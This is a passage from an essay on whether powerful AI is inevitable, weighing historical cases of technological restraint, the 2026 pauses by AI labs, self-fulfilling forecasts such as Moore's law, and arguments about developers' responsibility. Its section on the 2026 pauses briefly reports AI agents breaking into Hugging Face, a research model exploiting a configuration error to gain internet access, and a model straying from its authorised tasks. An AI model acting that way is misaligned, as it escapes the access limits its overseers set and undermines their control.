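The United States didn't decline strong encryption either. Americans could use it freely, but export limits led software companies to sell versions with shorter keys abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread overseas. Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers, but the government dropped its investigation of Zimmermann in 1996 without charging him. It lifted most of the export limits in 2000. Software is very hard to confine because anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and the same would be true of a powerful AI model once its files had leaked. Training one is easier to police, at least while it requires thousands of advanced chips.

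Some secrets have lasted much longer. Romans were buying Chinese silk by the first century BCE, and the trade was very profitable, but for some six centuries nobody in the Mediterranean world could raise silkworms. That changed in about 552, when, according to the historian Procopius, monks brought the eggs to Constantinople.

All three cases are about keeping a working technology from spreading. AI Impacts argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because copiers already know that the technology works and what it is worth. If so, smuggled machines and leaked programs are weak evidence that nobody can prevent a technology from being invented.

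### Weapons that most states have gone without

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons a better test than nuclear power, because no other weapon rivals them. Up to 1945, the case fits the competition argument well. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and fear of a German bomb drove the United States and Britain to build their own less than seven years later. They continued even after learning in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. But nobody had tried to ban the bomb in advance, and the countries involved were fighting a world war. The United States first proposed a plan for international control in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

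The later spread of nuclear weapons is harder to reconcile with the argument. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, far fewer than could build them. Sweden abandoned its weapons program in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had made. A defender of the argument can say that countries such as Germany and Japan rely on American protection as a kind of substitute, but South Africa had no such protector. It gave up its bombs as the Cold War ended and the threats it feared receded, so demand for a decisive weapon can fall when the rivalry behind it weakens.

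The ban on biological weapons shows how badly an agreement can fail without its members noticing. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, when the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The 1972 treaty that banned these weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous program after signing it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit to the program until 1992. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programs.

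The Soviet Union cheated, as the third premise would lead one to expect. But cheating gave it no decisive advantage that anyone has identified, and the United States did not resume making the weapons. An AI treaty that failed in the same way might be much more dangerous, because a single secret success could give the cheater a decisive advantage.

### Reactors and clones

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. According to AI Impacts, the share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s, and no US reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) attributes the shortfall mainly to public opposition and to safety rules that he says made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Slower growth in demand for electricity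 also hurt the industry.

Korzekwa describes how such a refusal can reinforce itself. When Americans stopped ordering reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so reactors stayed expensive and fewer customers wanted them. This also affected countries that had not refused, and AI Impacts says that those building new plants still use designs from before 1970. But France kept getting most of its electricity from reactors, and in 2025 the Italian cabinet approved a bill to allow them again, 38 years after Italians voted against them in a referendum. National refusals reduced the use of nuclear power and slowed its development, but did not prevent either.

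Human cloning is the best candidate for a technology that societies have prevented outright. Scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Many countries forbid human cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, and the 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding. Grace finds the case striking because countries barely pursue cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without an explicit agreement to abstain. One Chinese researcher did edit the genes of embryos that became twin girls in 2018, and a court sent him to prison.

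The incentive to clone humans is weak, however. Cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, and infertile couples have safer options. A government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait more than twenty years for the clone to finish studying, and the clone might not choose physics. Barnett and colleagues are right that cloning offers no quick advantage. Thirty years of restraint show that scientists can refrain from doing something feasible, but not that they would if it offered large, quick rewards.

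Korzekwa estimates that cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a form of geoengineering, could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. For decades most climate scientists avoided studying it. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. The taboo on writing about it could collapse quickly because it depended on respect for a few people, although opponents have continued to block experiments.

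Korzekwa himself raises the main doubt about this case. A country that paid to cool the planet would share the benefits with everyone, including its rivals. The world had trillions of dollars to gain, but it isn't clear that any government or company could have captured much of it. He expects the owners of AI to capture the gains from it more easily.

### A rule about decisive advantages

Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail only when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, a rule that lets them explain any refusal. Drago objects that they judge the advantage by the outcome. If they count a technology as decisive when somebody built it and not otherwise, no case could disprove the rule.

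The rule can be tested if a panel of engineers and military planners estimates, before the outcome is known, how much a new technology would add to the power of whoever had it first. Suppose the panel expects the technology to double a country's military or economic strength within ten years, and thinks at least five countries could build it. The rule would then predict that one of them will build it within thirty years of its becoming feasible, even if most of the world has banned it. A single technology that met these conditions and was still unbuilt after thirty years would count heavily against the rule.

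None of the six cases in the table refutes this version. Nuclear weapons would have met the test for a large advantage and were built, while cloning would not have met it. The Soviet Union built biological weapons despite a ban, which supports the rule if a panel would have counted those weapons as decisive, but that is doubtful. Nuclear weapons also provide little support, because there was no ban on building them. There seems to be no clear example of a determined worldwide attempt to prevent a decisive technology that nobody yet had, so the rule is largely untested in the situation that matters most for AI.

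A stricter version, that every country able to adopt a decisive technology will do so, is false, because dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons and haven't. Barnett and colleagues need something close to it when they argue that countries won't be able to keep declining AI. They could reply that a country without nuclear weapons can still prosper, while one without AI would fall further behind every year. That may be right, but it is a claim about AI's economic effects, and the history of nuclear weapons provides no evidence for it.

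Drago also argues against them with one of their own examples, energy. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels. Governments worried about the climate subsidised wind and solar power for decades before either was profitable, and both are now often cheaper than coal. People who disliked one technology created a substitute for it, so whether a substitute exists depends partly on earlier choices. Drago wants AI companies to similarly build systems that help workers so well that employers have little reason to replace them.

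The example shows that people can change the order in which technologies mature, but it is weaker evidence that they can give one up. Drago says renewables provide close to half of electricity, but the worldwide share is about a third, and the world still burns about as much coal as it ever has. The founders of Mechanize could also argue that solar power won customers only once it was cheap. For Drago's plan to work, AI that assists people would have to compete on cost and quality with AI that needs no people. The founders doubt that it could, for the reasons they give in their example of the cleaning robots.

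### How common restraint is, and how long it lasts

Grace argues that people hold back from valuable technologies much more often than talk of inevitability suggests. Besides cloning and nuclear power, she lists geoengineering, genetically modified food, new recreational drugs and much medical research. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

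She also gives cases in which a technology was delayed even though nobody was trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. If such a large reward went unclaimed for eleven years, economic incentives are weaker than proponents of the competition argument assume. Still, the delay ended, and penicillin then spread very quickly.

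Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) also argues that people delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically important technologies that many had thought inevitable. Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible examples, though he says many still need investigation. Such a list can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Some entries may also be technologies that weren't good enough. Batteries were a poor rival to gasoline for most of the twentieth century, so electric cars would have struggled even if nobody had been prejudiced against them.

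AI Impacts reports that most of the global pauses it has studied lasted about fifty years. It also cites a 2023 essay in which Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, argued that existing institutions might achieve a fifty-year pause in AI research by steadily tightening regulation. He thought an indefinite pause would require something like a worldwide police state. Most of the people now arguing about AI would not live to see the end of even a fifty-year pause. Grace complains that people in this debate treat any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all.

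AI Impacts doubts that a police state would sustain a thousand-year pause better than ordinary regulation would. Either would have to persuade each new generation that the pause was worth keeping, and a police state would not last if its own officials stopped believing in it. Few institutions have lasted that long, so this is mostly speculation.

Two features of AI make past successes less reassuring. Korzekwa points out that the risk from reactors grows with the number of reactors, so a country that builds half as many has roughly half the risk. But if a single AI system could endanger the world, a ban that stopped nine out of ten projects might achieve very little. Inspectors can also recognise a reactor early in its construction, while a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

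Kulveit objects to the Mechanize essay that humanity's capacity to coordinate may be growing. If he is right, the risk that an AI agreement would collapse might fall each decade. The strongest evidence for this may be the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which nearly every country stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers had substitutes, and no army needed the chemicals to win a war. Agreements about weapons have a worse recent record, and powerful AI would be both an industrial and a military technology.

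### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 some of the companies competing to build powerful AI began to hold back. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and in August the company said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

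On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing AI enough for safety work to keep up. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But President Trump said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

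Anthropic then acted alone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model until at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he did so to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than a hundred other employees. Smaller research projects continue.

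Amodei also asked Congress to limit how fast AI can be used to improve itself. Under his proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety research. Amodei thinks that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can make every company comply.

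OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied within hours with their own proposal. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes the proposal as a movable cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company could move to the next level only after showing that it had protections against that level's risks. Altman and Brockman did not specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

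These events are good evidence that companies can delay, even under intense competition and, in Anthropic's case, without an accident forcing it to. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a company that made no progress for six weeks would have agents with about four-fifths of the time horizon they would otherwise have had. That is a real setback, but not a ruinous one. Anthropic's share price rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News, although other good news for investors came out that day.

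These pauses are much weaker evidence that powerful AI can be prevented. The completed ones lasted weeks, and the companies used them to make further training safer. Some of their competitors kept going. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, notes that Google had released four new models since mid-October. It also quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right about the gaps, another company would probably overtake one that stopped alone for a year, and powerful AI would arrive only a little later.

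A joint slowdown would avoid that problem, but it might be illegal. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be lawful. The law exists because rivals do sometimes hold back together when it is profitable. AI companies might profit from a slowdown, since each new generation of models costs far more to train than the last. Nvidia, which sells them chips, would lose orders, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

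Amodei has said he will extend Anthropic's delay if its security work is not far enough along by January. A longer delay would be a better test of the competition argument, particularly if rivals kept training and Anthropic began to lose customers to them.

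## How belief in inevitability affects what is built, and who is responsible

Believing that powerful AI is inevitable can help bring it about. Anthropic's rivals will decide whether to keep training based partly on what they guess everyone else will do. A company that thinks powerful AI is coming with or without it has a strong reason to take part, and taking part makes powerful AI more likely.

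Robert Merton, the sociologist who analyzed multiple discoveries, called this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, depositors hear a false rumor that a sound bank is about to fail. If enough of them rush to withdraw their money, the bank does fail, because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash.

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study the same effect in technology. According to the summary of their work in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Rivals can add to the effect by starting their own projects.

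Suppose a technology needs $100 billion of research, and investors will pay only if they think it more likely than not to work. It has a 70 percent chance of working with the money and a 5 percent chance without it. If investors are optimistic, they will pay and 70 percent will be the right estimate, but if they are pessimistic, they won't pay and the right estimate will be 5 percent. Studying the technology alone can't settle which forecast to make, because each is correct if investors believe it. But if the money raised the chance to only 20 percent, optimistic investors would usually lose their investment, because belief can't achieve more than the money and work it leads to.

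### Moore's law as a plan

Moore's law began as a forecast about costs. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes how Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, worked out in 1965 how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spread the cost of the silicon but made a flaw that would ruin the chip more likely. On Moore's graph, which had only five points, the lowest-cost number of components had doubled every year. He extended the line for ten years and predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975, which proved quite accurate.

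In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to two years, partly because he expected a new kind of memory chip to leave designers little room to improve layouts further. The new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came sooner than he had forecast. He was right about the new doubling time but overestimated the number of components. Mollick argues that Moore's law looks so accurate partly because people kept revising it. The episode also shows a limit to self-fulfilling forecasts, since the industry's confidence in the new memory didn't make it work.

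Moore's law began as a forecast and gradually became a plan. A chipmaker can't shrink its transistors without new materials and machines from other companies, all ready at about the same time. A supplier that is ready years before the others may lose its investment, so all of them benefit from expecting the same date. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore and his associates promoted the law because Intel depended on other firms in this way, and that they set up industry roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of innovation.

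The first American roadmap appeared in 1992, following a workshop in 1991. Moore was technology chair of the industry's association that year, according to *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021). The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes how hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked out what chipmaking would require over the next fifteen years. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as later saying that his law had "almost" driven the industry "rather than just recording its progress". *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) quotes Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, as saying that "it's not a law of physics, it's about human belief".

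The roadmap can't have produced the whole pattern of growth, because much of that growth came before it. Kurzweil's curve for computing was rising exponentially before anyone had made an integrated circuit. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals, also describes a century of exponential growth in information technology.

Intel's chips allow a rough comparison of the periods before and after the roadmap. Its first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. A Pentium had nearly 5 million in 1995, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and Intel's newest large chip had about 3 billion in 2012. The transistor count doubled about every 2.2 years in the first period and every 1.8 years in the second. The 2012 chip was unusually big, which exaggerates the speedup, so the pace may hardly have changed.

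The roadmap may have helped even though the pace of progress stayed steady. Companies created it because Moore's law was getting harder to sustain, and progress might have slowed without it. But it couldn't hold off a slowdown indefinitely. *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) reports that the roadmap's makers adjusted their predictions several times to match a slowing trend, which they would not have needed to do if predictions were enough to produce progress. Shared expectations most likely helped firms keep to a schedule that was already physically possible and profitable.

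### What competitors believe about AI

Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. The competition Vinge's argument relies on depends on this belief, since a company has little reason to race for something it thinks nobody can build.

The founding of OpenAI fits this account. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email later became public in a lawsuit between them. They and others founded OpenAI that December, and Drago credits its release of ChatGPT with starting today's investment boom. So people who thought nobody could stop AI created a company that sped it up. But Google was already developing its own language models, so OpenAI may have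 affected when powerful AI arrives more than whether it does.

Governments can also reinforce the belief. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes an earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that this creates a "lock-in", in which governments need to get returns on their investments and keep the promises they have made.

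Dotson gives the example of American farming in the mid-twentieth century, when officials and businesses used the word "agribusiness" to present large-scale industrial farming as the next stage of progress. This helped justify policies that favored industrial farming, including subsidies for corporations, and those policies helped it spread. Dotson calls this a vicious circle, in which people who think nobody can steer technology don't try to, and the lack of steering then seems to prove them right.

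Not everyone who makes an alarming forecast takes part in such a circle, because predicting disaster if nobody acts is different from saying that action is useless. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifesto-style texts and say that all three kinds of narrative treat AI's path as predetermined. That description fits the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto better than the other two texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears AI could wipe out humanity, calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, says people can refuse harmful systems.

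Other critics focus on investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) defines "deep hype" as promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now, which lets them keep attracting money. It argues that promoters of a technology with vague uses can revise their promises after a disappointment, while failure is harder to explain away for a narrowly defined technology such as insulin. This is a fair description of promises to transform civilisation, but it fits dated predictions such as Vinge's less well. METR has also measured a great deal of progress that doesn't depend on anyone's promises.

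*The inevitability fetish*, a 2026 post by jodi7768, argues that technology executives need to call AI inevitable to raise the money to build it, and that without the money it would be less inevitable. The mechanism is plausible, but the post does not measure how much investment these claims attracted. Investors also look at sales and at what the systems can do.

### Two essays by chief executives

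Barkett examined such talk through a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long. He found the same four rhetorical moves in both.

| Move | What the author does | Altman | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-exemption | Distances himself from hype, then makes sweeping promises | Admits in a sentence that the story won't be entirely positive | Criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubled human lifespan |
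| Teleological naturalization | Presents AI as part of where history was already going | Puts an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages | Says AI will speed humanity toward democracy and Enlightenment values |
| Qualified acknowledgment | Grants a problem but keeps the optimistic conclusion | Says jobs will change, but mostly slowly | Lists five limits on what intelligence can speed up, then predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 |
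| Implicit indispensability | Makes his company seem necessary without discussing its business | Uses "we" for both humanity and the company | Names Anthropic only twice |

Altman and Amodei run competing companies and have different public views on risk. Barkett concludes that the similarity between their essays comes at least partly from the position their companies share, not only from their personalities or publicity strategies. Two essays are weak evidence for that, and Barkett has no comparison group, such as essays by executives in other industries. Amodei published his essay within weeks of Altman's, and Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may explain some of the resemblance.

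Some of his readings are open to dispute. When Amodei describes where humanity was "already headed", he is writing about democracy and the rule of law, not AI, and he hedges the claim with "at least as a statistical tendency". Altman writes that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can withhold their will. Amodei's 2026 call for a slower pace is also hard to reconcile with the idea that his position compels him to present the future as settled.

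Barkett acknowledges the most important limit of his method, which is that it shows how the essays make their case but not whether readers accept it. A forecast can fulfil itself only if it changes what people expect and do, so his study establishes at most the first step in that process. An experiment could go further by giving some readers the full essays and others a version without the passages about historical progress, then comparing the two groups' views on regulation.

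Barkett also says he is not arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AI. A claim can benefit the person making it and still be true. If a roofer who earns money from repairs says that every roof leaks, his word is no evidence about a particular roof, but that roof may still leak, and its owner should check it. Similarly, if AI executives would predict powerful AI whatever the evidence, their predictions give us no reason to think it less likely, but we should look elsewhere for evidence.

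### "If we don't build it, others will"

People who work on powerful AI sometimes use its supposed inevitability to defend what they do. Spelled out, the defence has five steps:

1. If this company doesn't build powerful AI, another will.
2. The other company's AI will arrive at about the same time and in much the same form.
3. So this company's work makes no real difference.
4. Nobody is to blame for work that makes no real difference.
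5. So this company is not to blame for what powerful AI does.

The first premise is about whether the outcome changes, the second about its timing and form, and the fourth about blame. A person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

The first premise is plausible for a single company with several capable rivals, but less so for the few researchers whom companies find hardest to replace. Drago points out that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, and reportedly added another 500 million after he refused. The premise is false for the companies as a group. Each of ten laboratories might be right that the other nine would carry on without it, but if all ten stopped, nobody would be left to carry on. If each laboratory builds because it expects the others to, their expectations also help make the premise true, as the investors' optimism did in the earlier example.

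Barnett and colleagues themselves reject the second premise when they write that the real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others. Suppose a company does a tenth of the work in its field, and powerful AI is five years away at the current pace. If the company closes and nobody takes over its work, powerful AI arrives nearly seven months later. If rivals take over half of its work, the delay is about three months.

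A few months' difference in when powerful AI arrives could matter a great deal. About 60 million people die each year, so if powerful AI soon led to cures for the main causes of death, a three-month delay might mean millions more deaths. If the AI were dangerous, the same three months might give researchers time to find a fatal flaw. If the founders of Mechanize would deserve credit for lives saved by building it sooner, they would also bear some responsibility for harm that a delay would have prevented.

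Some companies argue instead that a careful developer should build powerful AI before a careless one does. This argument is stronger than the five-step defence, but it contradicts the second premise, because it assumes that the form AI takes depends on who builds it. It also requires evidence that the company is more careful than its rivals and that its entry doesn't make them hurry. OpenAI's history gives some reason to think that a new entrant does make others hurry.

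The fourth premise would be doubtful even if a company changed neither the timing nor the form of powerful AI. The fact that someone else would do the same thing is a good reason to think that one person's refusal would achieve little, but a much weaker reason to think that person blameless. A man who takes a television from a shop that a crowd is looting has stolen it, even if someone else would have taken it. People who judge actions only by their consequences may reply that he did no additional harm, but few courts would acquit him for that reason.

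Blame also depends on what people foresee. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, guessed that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a hundred. Mechanize has since argued that people could live well on investments, charity and government support. That may be right, but anyone who speeds up automation while expecting wages to collapse is relying heavily on that support, and has more reason than most to help secure it.

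### The doctor and the lazy argument

In *On Fate*, Cicero reports an ancient puzzle called the lazy argument. According to the argument, a sick man is fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not he calls a doctor. He therefore has no reason to call one.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BCE, believed in fate but rejected this argument. He answered that some outcomes are fated only together with the actions that produce them. If Laius was fated to father Oedipus, for example, he was also fated to sleep with a woman. In the same way, the sick man may be fated to recover by calling a doctor.

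If powerful AI arrives in 2035, it will be because many thousands of people designed chips, built data centers and trained models. Even someone who knew the date in advance could not conclude that it would arrive whatever anyone did.

Chrysippus's answer doesn't refute the trajectory claim. If ten neighbors have already sent for doctors, the sick man doesn't need to call one. A defender of the trajectory claim thinks technology works the same way, because whenever one group declines to build something, another will build it. That could be true, but showing it requires evidence about the other groups, not just certainty about the outcome.

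Chrysippus also argued that people can deserve blame for actions that fate has settled. A push starts a cylinder rolling, but the cylinder rolls straight because of its shape, and the same push would send a cone around in a circle. Circumstances act on people in a similar way, and how people respond depends partly on their character. Drago similarly thinks people remain responsible for choices that their incentives favored, and compares "the incentives made me do it" with the excuse of following orders. The engineer's excuse is weaker than the soldier's, because a soldier who disobeys may face prison, while an engineer who turns down a job at an AI company usually has other offers.

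### Technocalvinism

Drago coined "technocalvinism" for the view that technological development is preordained, and that people can't control it and so aren't to blame for speeding it up. He took the name from John Calvin, the Protestant reformer who taught that God had decided before each person's birth whether to save or damn them.

The first two parts describe the Mechanize essay well. The third is less fair, because the essay defends full automation mainly as a good thing, and people who think they are doing good don't need an excuse. The name is also misleading, since Calvin taught that predestination excused no one and that the damned were guilty of their own sins.

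Drago also points out that people who call an outcome certain often work hard to bring it about. Marx called for the revolution he said was coming, Calvin preached constantly to convert people, and Mechanize recruits engineers. Drago concludes that anyone who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it.

Chrysippus's answer shows why this doesn't follow. Calvin could see preaching as God's way of reaching the people he had chosen. The founders of Mechanize could likewise think that automation is certain because people like them will work on it. Even if they think others would do it without them, they may want it sooner or want to be the ones who profit.

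Recruiting therefore doesn't prove that a company is insincere. But a company that pays an engineer must expect her work to change something, even if only when AI is built or who profits from it, and both are responsible for that change. Drago adds that claiming inevitability is the technocalvinists' most effective recruiting tactic, but he offers no evidence from people who took the jobs. He also has a stake in the question because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to help individuals keep competing with automated systems.

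### Seat belts

In 1910 a forecaster could have correctly predicted from rising car sales that most American families would one day own a car, but she could not have worked out from those sales how safe the cars would be. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the United States began requiring belts in new cars in 1968. If carmakers had fitted simpler belts decades earlier, they would have saved many lives, and her forecast would have been just as accurate.

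The pattern claim leaves similar choices open for AI. A fatalist thinks effort is pointless because the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Someone who makes the pattern claim thinks only that people will probably keep doing what has produced progress so far. She can expect powerful AI within ten years and still campaign for independent testing, limits on who may use the most dangerous systems, or a delay while engineers improve security. jodi7768 complains that talk of inevitability combines three claims: that people can't stop AI, that they shouldn't, and that they should build it as fast as possible. The second and third don't follow from the first, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't mean doctors should hasten death.

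Competition limits these choices but doesn't remove them. A company that adds a costly safeguard may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it mattered that the seat belt rule applied to every carmaker selling in the United States.

Some of these choices may also be available only for a limited time. Drago argues that companies have a strong incentive to build AI that assists workers as long as most people still earn wages and can pay for it. If automation eliminates enough of those wages, the market for such tools could shrink before they are good enough to compete.
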